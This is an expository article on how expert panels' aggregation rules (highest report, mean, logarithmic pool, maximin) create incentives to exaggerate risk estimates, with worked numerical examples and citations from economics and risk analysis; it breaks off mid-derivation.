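# Strategic exaggeration by experts when decision rules reward extreme estimates

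## Expert panels, decision rules and reasons to misreport

Experts exaggerate strategically when they give a decision maker an estimate more extreme than the one they believe, in order to move the decision. They can exaggerate upward, for example by overstating the chance of a disaster to win funds for protection, or downward. The problem is studied by economists and by social choice theorists, who work on rules for combining many people's votes or judgments. It arises because governments, regulators and companies often have to act on a risk that nobody can measure directly, with advisers who disagree about its size. For instance, civil authorities near a restless volcano ask volcanologists for the odds of an eruption.

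In *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) point out that most of the mathematics of combining expert opinions assumes the experts are honest. They mention the US Food and Drug Administration as a reason to doubt this. The agency follows its advisory committees about 70% of the time, and conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies.

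### From many reports to one figure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent Delphi study with a large panel. In a Delphi study, members give estimates over several rounds and learn something about the others' answers between rounds. The 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. For 18 of the 24, the panel put the chance at 10% or more if present trends continue. Because the experts' answers differed, reporting an estimate for the whole panel requires a rule for combining them.

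A related procedure is called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. In the version that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The organisers collate these estimates and focus the discussion on where the experts disagree most. Everyone then estimates again, and the organisers use a formula to combine the second set of estimates. These may still differ, because the experts don't have to agree or change their first estimates.

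Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call such a formula an aggregation rule, a function that assigns one collective judgment to each possible list of individual judgments. The choice of rule can greatly affect the result. For example, five experts, all reporting honestly, might put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

| Rule | Panel figure |
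|---|---|
| Minimum (the lowest report) | 1% |
| Median (the middle report) | 5% |
| Mean (the sum divided by five) | 11.6% |
| Maximum (the highest report) | 40% |

The minimum, median and maximum each select one report by rank, so the panel figure is always a number that some expert gave. The mean combines all five reports, and here it is higher than four of the five experts think is right, because the 40% report alone contributes 8 of the 11.6 percentage points.

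Suppose the decision maker spends $10 million on protection for every percentage point in the panel's combined estimate. The same five honest answers then lead to a budget of $10 million under the minimum, $50 million under the median, $116 million under the mean and $400 million under the maximum. An expert who can work this out has a reason to care which rule is used, and perhaps to consider more than the truth when filling in the form.

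### Belief and target

An expert's *belief* is the probability the expert privately thinks is right, and the *report* is the figure the expert submits. The *panel figure* is the single number the rule produces from all the reports. The *target* is the figure the expert wants the decision maker to act on. *Exaggeration* is a report that lies further from the middle of the panel than the belief does, whether it overstates or understates that belief.

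The panel figure an expert wants can differ from what the expert believes. Suppose the 5% expert considers the catastrophe three times as bad as the decision maker assumes. At $10 million a point, a 5% chance leads to a budget of $50 million, but this expert wants $150 million. The decision maker will spend that much only if the panel figure is 15%, so the expert's target is 15% even though the expert still believes the chance is 5%. Economists use the term *bias* for the gap between the action an adviser wants and the action the decision maker would want with the same information. The term does not imply that the adviser has made a mistake.

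In a reply to a critic, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1996) made much the same distinction in plainer words. He urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific issues, while "what to do" is a choice about values. A target differs from a belief about the odds because it already includes a judgment about what to do.

### Three motives for misreporting

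Sincere disagreement alone can tempt experts to misreport. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, model a group whose members all want more collective wealth and share the same attitude to risk. They differ only over probabilities, and because the difference does not come from private information, hearing the other figures does not resolve it. Each member wants the group's figure to match their own belief. If the panel takes the mean, its figure of 11.6% is more than double what the 5% expert thinks right, so that expert could report below 5% to bring the panel's figure closer to what they believe. Chambers and colleagues suspect that such misreporting is common on environmental and health questions and makes opinion look more polarised than it is, but they base this on their model and offer no measurements of real panels.

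The expert with a belief of 5% and a target of 15% has a different motive: they want more caution than the decision maker would choose on the same belief. Other experts want less. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe a firm that underestimates the cost of a project to make its bid competitive. They also note that environmental risk analyses often use deliberately "conservative" models, which raise the estimated harm. An analyst who does this openly deceives nobody, but problems arise when the decision maker mistakes the high estimate for a best guess and adds a second safety margin.

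Climate scientists and their critics have long argued about this motive. In a 1989 magazine interview, Schneider described a "double ethical bind": scientists should tell the public all their doubts and caveats, but they also want to reduce the danger, and media coverage favours frightening scenarios with the doubts left out. Critics have quoted the passage ever since as a licence to exaggerate. Schneider answered that he had been complaining about the bind, that the economist Julian Simon had falsely attributed words about "stretching the truth" to him, and that critics usually left out his closing hope that scientists would be both honest and effective. RealClimate, a blog on climate science, describes how a scientist who wants people to act may instead play down the worst cases, if fear makes people give up. So the wish for action does not by itself tell us whether a report will overstate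 or understate the danger.

Reputation and attention supply a third motive, and here an expert may not care about the decision at all. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, set out how this works with a forecaster who has some public information, summed up in a commonly known estimate μ, and a private signal s. If the public information has precision ν and the signal has precision τ (the more precise, the less noise), the honest forecast is the weighted average

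(νμ + τs) / (ν + τ).

A forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to put less weight on the signal s than an honest forecast would. The audience will later compare the forecast with the outcome and infer the signal behind it. A signal far from the consensus will probably turn out to contain a large error, so it is safer to stay near the consensus. A contest in which the most accurate forecaster takes the prize has the opposite effect. A forecaster who is right along with everybody else has to share the prize. Moving slightly away from the consensus hardly lowers the chance of being right but noticeably reduces the number of people to share with, so the forecaster puts too much weight on s. In the model, the two incentives cancel and leave forecasts honest only at one exact mix of the two concerns.

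Concern for reputation may also push estimates in one direction. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists lean towards less alarming predictions, partly because of professional norms of restraint and moderation. In a passage quoted in Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama*, they suggest fear as a further cause, since a scientist who has seen colleagues accused of alarmism may understate results to avoid the same treatment. Only fear fits strategic misreporting at all well, because a scientist who has absorbed the norm of restraint may believe the lower number.

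### Honest extremity and honest error

An expert who reports an extreme estimate, such as 40%, may sincerely believe it. Experts can stay very far apart even when they have good reason to listen to each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament on threats to humanity that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run threat from AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's estimates. Stubborn but sincere disagreement would produce that result, and so would forecasters defending a target. The tournament therefore can't rule out misreporting, but it makes it hard to treat a wide spread of estimates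 as suspicious in itself.

Experts also make mistakes. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt separate cognitive biases, which come from faulty reasoning, from motivational biases, which come from what a person wants to be true or to happen. Cognitive biases include anchoring (starting from a number and adjusting too little), overestimating the probability of events that come easily to mind, and giving ranges that are too narrow. An expert who has just studied a vivid disaster may, in good faith, report a probability of 40% where a calmer assessment would give 10%.

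Motivational biases are harder to classify because Montibeller and von Winterfeldt include unconscious ones. For example, people underestimate how long a software project will take even when they gain nothing by it. They report what they believe, but a wish has altered that belief, so the error may be serious without being misreporting.

A report of 40% might come from an expert who believes 40%, one who believes 15% and wants to raise the mean, or one who has misjudged the evidence. These cases are hard to distinguish using statistics on the reports. Using *Business Week*'s surveys of US growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004, Marinovic and colleagues estimate that forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, when the honest weight would have been about 0.13. This suggests that forecasters were competing for attention, but Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence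 would produce the same pattern and that differences in the forecasters' starting opinions may have inflated the estimate.

### Three ideas from the theory of voting and games

Working out when exaggeration benefits experts requires an assumption about what they want. The usual assumption is that they have *single-peaked preferences*. Each expert has one most preferred panel figure, the target, and on either side of it likes figures less the further away they are. An expert with a target of 5% prefers 10% to 40%, and 2% to 1%. The assumption doesn't determine whether this expert prefers 2% or 10%, because they lie on opposite sides of the target. The assumption can fail when, for example, an expert thinks a half-built flood barrier is useless, and so may prefer either full funding or none to any amount in between.

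Chambers and colleagues object more generally to theories in which experts just want the panel figure "closer" to their own. They argue that one cannot predict who will misreport without saying what decision follows and what people want from it. This is a fair point, and it is why the example above attaches a budget to the five experts. Theories of closeness do, however, cover many decisions at once.

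A rule is *strategy-proof* if no expert can bring the panel figure closer to the target by reporting something other than the target, whatever the others report. Laraki and Varloot recall from older theorems that without the single-peaked assumption, or some other restriction on preferences, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed expert always decides. A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to misstate a target, but the target may differ from the expert's belief. If the expert with a belief of 5% has a target of 15%, this expert does best to report 15%, and the decision maker still does not learn the belief.

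The other idea is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports such that no one gains by changing only their own. A panel might settle on such a set, but the reports in it need not be true. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. If everyone says zero, nobody gains by saying anything else, so that is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to say 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work.

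Experts who have an opportunity to misreport may not take it. Dietrich and List observe that this depends on how much the experts know about one another's judgments, and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. Experts probably learn more about one another's judgments in panels with several rounds, since strategic experts can get this information from the same discussion that helps honest ones reconsider.

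### Why rare and distant catastrophes are the hardest case

Many forecasters have reason to report honestly because their forecasts are repeatedly checked against outcomes. Someone who says 40% for rain every day while believing 10% will look bad within a month or two. A single catastrophe provides no such series of outcomes. If the event that the five experts are judging does not happen, the evidence favours the 1% expert over the 40% expert by 99 to 60, or 1.65 to 1, because they gave that outcome chances of 99% and 60%. Between the 1% and the 5% expert, the ratio is 99 to 95, which is almost even. If the event does happen, the evidence favours the 40% expert over the 1% expert by 40 to 1, but the decision will be long past. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doubts the estimates but accepts that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too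 late to use.

Exaggeration is harder to detect when forecasts concern the distant future. In their work on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues note that the correct answers to long-run questions may not arrive for decades, and that the effects of a policy can rarely be settled because nobody sees what would have happened without it. A decision maker who heeds a warning and then sees no disaster cannot tell whether the safeguard worked or the estimate was inflated. Nearer events might provide a substitute test, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good proxies for these long-run outcomes elusive. Laraki and Varloot rule out paying experts for accuracy in such cases for similar reasons.

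When nobody can check experts' claims, some models predict that they will exaggerate and others that they will conform. In the basic model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who care only about reputation, and who know the outcome will never be observed, all repeat the common view to hide the noise in their own information. Marinovic and colleagues also discuss a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole, in which people know how good their private information is and the audience judges them without seeing the outcome. A bold statement then suggests good information, so people overstate.

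## Worst-case rules and how one panelist can decide the outcome

A decision maker who acts on the highest report from the panel of five spends $400 million on protection, whatever the four less alarmed experts report. Because one member can override everyone else, this rule can encourage exaggeration, but only partly. How much reason an expert has to exaggerate depends on the gap between the panel figure they want and the one they believe is right, and on how much control they have over that figure. An expert who controls it outright has less reason to exaggerate than one who only influences it strongly.

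### Acting on the highest report

Suppose the 40% expert wants the decision maker to act on the expert's true belief, so the target is also 40%. An honest report achieves that, whereas reporting 60% would push the panel figure too high and reporting 20% would leave it too low. The other four experts would prefer a lower figure but cannot get one. The 5% expert can report 5%, 1% or zero, and the panel figure stays at 40%. Only a report above 40% would change it, and that would move it in the wrong direction, so with these targets no expert gains by lying.

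The results differ for other targets. In each row below, one expert picks the report that best serves their target while the other four report their beliefs.

| Belief | Target | Best report | Panel figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 5% | anything up to 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 15% | anything up to 40% | 40% |

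An expert whose honest estimate is 40%, but who wants more caution than the decision maker would choose, can raise the panel figure to 60% by reporting 60%. If the same expert worries about wasted money and wants a figure of 20%, reporting 20% works just as well, but understating can't lower the panel figure below 10%, the next-highest report. The expert whose honest estimate is 10% has no influence when reporting it, but can set the panel figure at 50% by reporting 50%. The expert who believes 5% and wants a panel figure of 15% can't bring it down from 40%.

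In every row, reporting the target does at least as well as reporting anything else. If the expert's target is above the highest of the other four reports, reporting the target makes it the panel figure. If the target is at or below that highest report, the expert can't bring the figure any lower, and reporting anything higher moves it further from the target. The expert doesn't need to guess what the others will report, so the highest-report rule is strategy-proof. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the lowest-report rule is too.

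So under this rule, experts exaggerate only up to the figure they want the panel to reach. An expert who wants 60% reports 60%, whereas under the mean the same expert would have to report well over 60% to offset the lower reports. Two alarmed experts don't push each other's reports higher either. If the 10% expert wants 50% and the 40% expert wants 60%, they report those numbers and the panel figure is 60%, which the 10% expert considers too high.

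The decision maker still doesn't learn what anyone believes, because the panel figure, though labelled a probability, is the most cautious *target* on the panel.

### Certificates that need every signature

Some regulators might ask for signatures instead of numbers, and let an activity go ahead only if every member certifies that its risk is below a threshold, say 20%. On the honest panel, four experts sign and the 40% expert refuses, so the activity stops. This is the highest-report rule reduced to a yes or a no, which removes a reason not to exaggerate too much. When the budget rises with the panel figure, an expert who overshoots the target gets a budget they think is too large. Under the certificate rule, the 10% expert who dislikes the activity for some unrelated reason can stop it by claiming a risk of 20% or of 90%, and the higher claim has no downside for them except perhaps embarrassment.

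Supporters of the activity have much less power than opponents. The 40% expert could allow the activity by hiding their doubts, but only because the other four have already signed. The 1% expert can't get it approved, whatever estimate they give.

Outsiders can't easily tell why a panelist has refused to certify, because the panelist can always cite the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In 2011, the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues note that some vetoes presumably come from national interest and others from a sincere judgment about the common good.

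Honest panels run into trouble too. The main concern of Bostrom and colleagues is the opposite situation, in which any one member of a group can go ahead alone, for instance by publishing a dangerous discovery. They treat the veto as the same problem with the sign reversed. In their model each member's estimate equals the truth plus an independent random error. If p is the chance that one member errs badly enough to block something that should pass, the chance that at least one of N members does so is

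1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true risk is one standard deviation of error below the threshold, so the activity should go ahead, and experts' errors are independent and normally distributed. Even if nobody exaggerates, a single expert will wrongly refuse the activity 16% of the time. Under a worst-case rule, a panel of four will wrongly refuse it about half the time, a panel of five 58% of the time and a panel of ten 82% of the time.

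In return, the regulator misses fewer dangers. If the true risk lies one standard deviation above the threshold, a single expert wrongly certifies the activity as safe 16% of the time, but five independent experts all make that mistake only about once in 10,000 cases. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing a danger does far more harm than losing the activity.

If a rule allows protection only when all panel members agree that the risk is high, the lowest reported estimate, rather than the highest, determines the outcome, so an industry that wants no protection needs only one friendly member.

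### The logarithmic pool and the power of zero

Forecasters sometimes combine estimates with the logarithmic pool, which nobody designed as a precautionary rule but which can give one member just as much control. To use it, convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, and take the nth root for a panel of n:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

This is the geometric mean of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also describes it as the ordinary mean of the experts' log-odds (the logarithms of their odds). The five honest reports give pooled odds of about 0.060, or a probability of 5.7%.

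| Reports | Logarithmic pool | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| 1% becomes one in a million | 0.95% | 11.4% |
| 40% becomes 99.9999% | 51% | 23.6% |
| 1% becomes zero | 0% | 11.4% |

Lowering a report from 1% to one in a million changes the probability by less than one percentage point, which barely moves the mean, but it divides the odds by about 10,000. With five members, the pooled odds fall by a factor of a little over six, the fifth root of 10,000. A positive probability can be arbitrarily small, so one member can lower the pooled probability as far as they like, and a report of exactly zero makes the whole product zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. A report of 100% likewise forces the result to 100%. If one member reports zero and another reports 100%, the formula is undefined.

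The logarithmic pool gives experts a reason to exaggerate even when they only want the panel's figure to match their own belief. If the others report honestly, the 40% expert must report about 99.999% to bring the pool to 40%, and the 1% expert must report a little over one in a million to bring it to 1%. Their reports must be this extreme because each expert has only a fifth of the weight and must outweigh the other four. So the criticism that rules rewarding extreme estimates encourage exaggeration applies much better to the logarithmic pool than to the highest-report rule.

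For rare catastrophes, understatement is probably easier to get away with than overstatement. Colleagues may not question an estimate of one in a million, because it looks ordinary for a rare disaster, but they would question an estimate of 99.999%.

People use the logarithmic pool because it is sensitive to differences between low probabilities, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out. If a volcanologist has excellent evidence that an eruption this month is almost impossible, reporting one in a million instead of 1% barely changes a mean. The work on latent agents goes further and treats the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the linear pool (a weighted mean). It models a neural network as a group of agents, in which a zero can express how much an agent detests an outcome. On a risk panel, a veto lets members use a question about beliefs to vote on what they want. *A Comparison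 of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which compares two procedures for collecting expert judgments, uses linear pooling and warns that under the logarithmic pool, one expert with very different bounds can rule out values that most of the panel consider plausible.

A real panel came close to this during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety pooled its members' estimates of nuclear risk by the geometric mean of odds, after dropping the highest and lowest because they were so extreme (Samotsvety 2022). In October seven members estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. Their answers ranged from one in 100 million to 1%, and the group published 0.066%. The seven listed forecasts give that figure if one again drops the highest and lowest.

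Pooling all seven forecasts would have given about 0.02%. Leaving out the forecast of one in 100 million gives about 0.10%, so one person would have cut the group's estimate to a fifth. The mean of the seven is about 0.20%. Nothing suggests that the forecaster had a motive to mislead, but the same number from a saboteur would have had the same effect. Samotsvety noted that with so few forecasts, the results were fairly sensitive to each one.

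### Panel size and the choice of members

Under the highest-report rule, the number of experts affects the result even when all are honest and equally accurate. Assume that each expert's estimate equals the true risk plus an independent, normally distributed error. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of n such errors. The errors are symmetric, so the highest error is on average half that gap. The last column of the table assumes a true risk of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

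| Members | Expected highest error, in standard deviations | Expected panel figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 14.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 19.0% |

If each percentage point adds $10 million to the budget, an official who enlarges the panel from five to fifty members raises the expected budget by about $43 million without any new evidence about the risk. If the rule used the lowest report instead, a panel of fifty would bring the expected figure down to about 1%.

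Independence is a strong assumption because experts read the same journals and share many of their errors. A shared error moves all the estimates together without spreading them apart. If the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.5, the numbers in the middle column shrink by about 30%, to 0.82 for five members and 1.59 for fifty, so panel size still has an effect, but a weaker one.

An official who wants a particular answer can choose panel members deliberately instead of adding them at random. Adding one expert whose sincere estimate is 70% raises the highest report to 70% and the budget to $700 million, but would raise the mean only from 11.6% to 21.3%. An official who wants a small budget has to keep alarmed experts off the panel, since adding fifty who all say 1% would make no difference. Leaving out the 40% expert cuts spending from $400 million to $100 million. The dispute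 over a worst-case panel may well take place when someone decides who is qualified to sit on it, before any expert submits an estimate, so a search for strategic reports would miss it.

So far each expert has had a fixed target. An expert who just wants the panel figure to be correct, and who accepts that their own estimate may be off, faces a different problem. Their report affects the highest-report figure only if everybody else has reported lower, and in that case they have probably overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. Sensible bidders shade their bids by bidding what the item would be worth to them *given that they had won*.

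In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, several agents each decide whether to launch a project whose true value could be positive or negative, and each has a noisy estimate of that value. The value and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent acting alone should launch on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should launch only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

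By the same reasoning, each member of the panel of five with errors of 4 points should subtract about 4.7 points from their own estimate if they have nothing else to go on. If all of them do, the highest report is correct on average, but each member has reported less than their own evidence suggests, for public-spirited reasons. The proof that reporting the target is always best doesn't apply to them, because their target would change if they learned what the others think. Not everyone will subtract the right amount, either. Members who never doubt themselves are the most likely to leave their estimates unchanged, and under this rule they will often decide the outcome.

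### When every option has a worst case

A panel's single estimate for one danger omits the possibility that protective action will also turn out badly. To account for this, a decision maker can ask the experts for probabilities of everything that matters and apply maximin. The decision maker works out how each action would fare if each expert in turn were right, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

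Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, so each percentage point of risk adds $10 million to the expected loss. A vaccination programme costing $150 million would remove the risk entirely. If the expert who reports 40% is right, doing nothing has an expected cost of $400 million. The programme costs $150 million whichever expert is right, so a decision maker following the worst-case rule chooses it. As under the highest-report rule, one expert reporting a risk above 15% is enough to produce this choice.

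The worst-case rule has softer versions. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, describes a decision maker who is unsure how far to trust each expert, and so keeps a set of possible weights and judges each action by the weights that make it look worst. If the set includes every possible weighting, the most alarming expert gets all the weight. Suppose instead that no expert can get more than 40%. For the danger of doing nothing, the harshest permitted weights put 40% on the highest report (40%), 40% on the next (10%) and 20% on the middle one (5%), which gives 16 + 4 + 1 = 21%. The cap nearly halves the figure, which would otherwise be 40%. But it also gives the expert who reported 40% a new reason to lie, because they can now raise the figure to their honest belief of 40% only by reporting 87.5%.

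Now suppose the vaccine has a possible side effect that would also cost $1 billion, and the most worried expert puts its chance at 10%. The programme's worst expected cost is then $250 million, still below the $400 million for doing nothing. An expert who opposes the programme can reverse the decision by putting the chance of the side effect at 30%, which raises the programme's worst expected cost to $450 million. The expert who put the chance of the catastrophe at 40% can respond by raising that estimate to 50%, and the opponent can then raise the side-effect estimate to 40%.

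This contest ends only when the opponent reports a chance above 85%. The programme's worst cost then exceeds $1 billion, and doing nothing cannot look worse than that, even at a 100% probability of catastrophe. The opponent wins because the programme costs money, regardless of either side's evidence. An expert who cares only about which action the decision maker picks may as well report the most extreme estimate possible, whereas under the highest-report rule an expert had to be careful not to overshoot. The critics of worst-case rules are right about this case, and experts exaggerate in both directions at once.

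The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should guard against possible harm without waiting for proof. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects to the strong form of the principle that "it leads in no direction at all." In 1998, a meeting of scientists, officials and activists produced a strong version, the Wingspread Declaration, which calls for precautionary measures even where cause and effect are not fully established and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. But regulation, inaction and everything in between can all endanger health or the environment, so the principle, read literally, forbids all of them. Opponents and supporters of the vaccine can therefore cite it with equal ease.

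The 1992 Rio Declaration is milder. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. That wording allows for comparing costs, so most of Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to it, but it gives much less guidance.

Sunstein argues that people find the strong principle helpful, even though it forbids everything, because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses from the present state more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and notice dangers that come easily to mind. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, or overlook the side effects of regulation. He adds that self-interested people exploit the principle, as when European farmers invoke precaution to hold off American competitors, who rely far more on genetically modified crops.

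An adviser can also sway the result by choosing which outcomes the form lists, which is less conspicuous than inflating a number. If the form asks about the catastrophe and leaves out the side effect, the 40% expert prevails without exaggerating. If it lists six things that could go wrong with the vaccine, its opponents can cite six worst cases. *The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson, 1997) similarly concludes that maximin's results depend on how the decision is framed, and that caution in each part can add up to incaution overall. A government that lets each of ten panels budget for its own most alarming report may run out of money before it addresses the most serious of the ten dangers.

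### The case for looking at the worst, and who gets to define it

It can still be reasonable to pay attention to the most worried expert. Any summary in the middle of the range discards information, sometimes the information that matters most. Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, argue that a policymaker whose experts are very far apart may have no meaningful probability to work with. They draw on a 1972 result by the economists Arrow and Hurwicz, which holds that rational choice in this situation depends on the extremes rather than the midpoint, and apply it to global warming policy. *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* also warns that, for unprecedented or very complex problems, acting on the average of the experts' distributions may produce poor policy. It suggests exploring the consequences of many different weightings instead.

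Caution also has some historical support. Despite his criticism, Sunstein thinks it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, and he cites a collection of cases in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos.

Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) offer a different defence in *Disagreement Aversion*, which is that disagreement is itself a warning. A chief executive is considering a project that could gain 10, lose 10 or break even. One expert is certain that it will break even. The other gives a gain and a loss a 50% chance each. Both expect zero on average, but the executive might reasonably decline because their disagreement suggests that nobody understands the project. In the paper's model, the executive combines the forecasts cautiously, giving more weight to pessimistic views. At the most cautious extreme, the executive would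 take the lower of the two experts' probabilities of at least breaking even (50%) and the lower of their probabilities of a gain (zero). The combined forecast is then a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of breaking even. That is an average loss of 5, which is worse than either expert expects.

Bommier and colleagues don't consider lying because they assume that the experts share the decision maker's aims. If the experts' aims differ, the second expert in the example could block the project without claiming that it will lose money on average. That expert would only have to say that the result is very uncertain, which is very hard to refute.

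Hansson's objection applies even to honest experts. In its purest form, maximin ignores probabilities. The decision maker compares the worst *possible* result of each action, so a disaster with a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as much as it would if its chance were one half. An expert can therefore change the decision just by getting a bad enough scenario onto the list of possible results. Hansson concludes that the decision maker has to leave out far-fetched scenarios, but that it is difficult to draw the line in a principled way. He also points out that maximin requires some way of comparing very different harms, since otherwise nobody can say which result is worst. An adviser with a stake in the decision has an incentive to influence both judgments.

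In *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Elkin (2021) discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's ecumenical principle, which holds that a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views, including those of experts who aren't prominent or influential. Peterson distrusts averages because they can look more precise than the evidence allows. Elkin partly shares this worry. If one medical expert gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and another gives it 90%, the average of 60% hides the disagreement and suggests that the evidence favours the treatment. Elkin proposes that the decision maker keep both numbers, and mentions maximin as one possible way to act on them.

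The ecumenical principle is an attractive way of *listening* to experts. It protects the lone dissenter who has noticed something the others missed, and a decision maker who knows that opinions run from 30% to 90% is better informed than one who knows only the average. The principle becomes a problem when the decision maker combines it with maximin. Each new expert can widen the range but never narrow it, so a single newcomer may be able to settle the decision, and the principle forbids turning them away for being obscure. It also gives no way to distinguish an obscure expert from someone who isn't an expert at all. Anyone using a worst-case rule needs to decide how to make that distinction before the reports come in, because afterwards everyone can see whose admission would change the result.

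## Averaging and the escalation of opposed exaggerations

When a decision maker takes the mean of five reports, each expert can move the panel figure by one percentage point by changing their own report by five. Every report affects the result, whereas under the highest-report rule most don't. But experts can now rarely do best by reporting the figure they want the panel to reach. Suppose each member of the panel (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, with an honest mean of 11.6%) wants the panel figure to match their own belief. If the others report honestly, the 10% expert can lower the mean to 10% by reporting 2%. The 40% expert would need to report 182% to raise the mean to 40%, so this expert reports 100%, which raises it to 23.6%.

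After that, a report of 2% is no longer low enough for the 10% expert, who drops to zero, but the resulting figure of 21.6% is still too high for them. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, call this second step *counter-exaggeration*, meaning the extra misreporting an expert does to cancel out someone else's, beyond what they would have done on an honest panel.

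### The limits of the scale

In the model, each expert knows one part of the truth. For example, five volcanologists might each monitor a different sign of danger, such as seismic activity, gas, or swelling of the ground. Each gives a danger score from 0 to 100, and officials average the scores mechanically. The experts agree that the average of their honest scores would be correct, but each is biased towards a somewhat higher or lower figure. They know one another's biases but not one another's readings.

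Rausser and colleagues show that each expert does best to add a fixed amount to the honest score, as far as the scale allows:

amount added = n × bias + the total that the others are expected to take off.

The first term is ordinary exaggeration, multiplied by n because each expert has only 1/n of the weight. The second is counter-exaggeration. Suppose the seismologist has a bias of +4 points, the gas chemist has one of −4, and the other three experts are honest. The seismologist adds 20 points. The chemist would have subtracted 20 anyway, and now subtracts 40 to offset this. The seismologist then adds 60, and the chemist subtracts 80. They can never settle, because the seismologist wants the distortions to total +20 and the chemist wants them to total −20.

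Only the ends of the scale stop the experts from exaggerating further. Without limits on the permitted reports, the model has no equilibrium in which each expert follows a definite reporting rule. With limits on both sides, it has exactly one such equilibrium, in which at most one expert has no chance of hitting a limit. An expert who adds 40 points reports 100 for every honest score from 60 upwards, so the officials can't tell those scores apart. In this model, the harm comes from losing that information. When nobody hits a limit, the experts can anticipate and offset one another's distortions.

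Rausser and colleagues find that banning the most extreme scores gains nothing when the experts' biases mirror each other and are small compared with the spread of honest scores. As long as the scale still covers every honest score, a tighter limit reduces the experts' exaggeration by the same amount and leaves them exactly as well off. If the scale becomes too narrow to cover those scores, everyone does worse. They also find that a biased expert is worth adding to the panel if nobody else has examined that expert's part of the problem, since a distorted score still carries some information.

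Many risk quantities, such as the number of deaths or the cost of damage, have a floor but no ceiling. The expert with the strongest upward bias then gets the figure they want on average, while everyone else understates, even an expert whose bias is nearly as large. A simpler case with fixed, known targets shows why. Suppose five experts want officials to prepare for damage of $10 million, $20 million, $50 million, $100 million and $400 million. The first four report zero, the minimum. The fifth reports $2 billion, which makes the mean $400 million. The highest-report rule would have produced the same figure, but the reports would have matched the experts' targets.

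### Experts who disagree only about the odds

Opposed exaggerations can escalate even when the experts don't have opposed biases. In the model of Chambers and colleagues, the experts disagree only about the probability, and they know one another's beliefs. The two-person case is short enough to derive in full.

A group divides one unit of wealth between two assets, one of which pays out only if the catastrophe happens and the other only if it doesn't. If the group's probability of catastrophe is q, it chooses the share x for the first asset that maximises

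q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x).

Because of the logarithm, extra wealth matters less the more there is. At the maximum, q/x = (1 − q)/(1 − x), so x = q. A member with a private belief of p judges this choice by p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which by the same algebra is highest when q = p. So each member's target is their own belief, as was assumed in the earlier examples.

Members a and b now report r_a and r_b, and the group takes the mean. Member a wants (r_a + r_b)/2 to equal p_a, so a's best report is

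r_a = 2p_a − r_b,

or the nearest number between 0 and 100%. Member b reasons the same way. If their beliefs differ, the mean can't match both, so at least one of them must end up at a limit.

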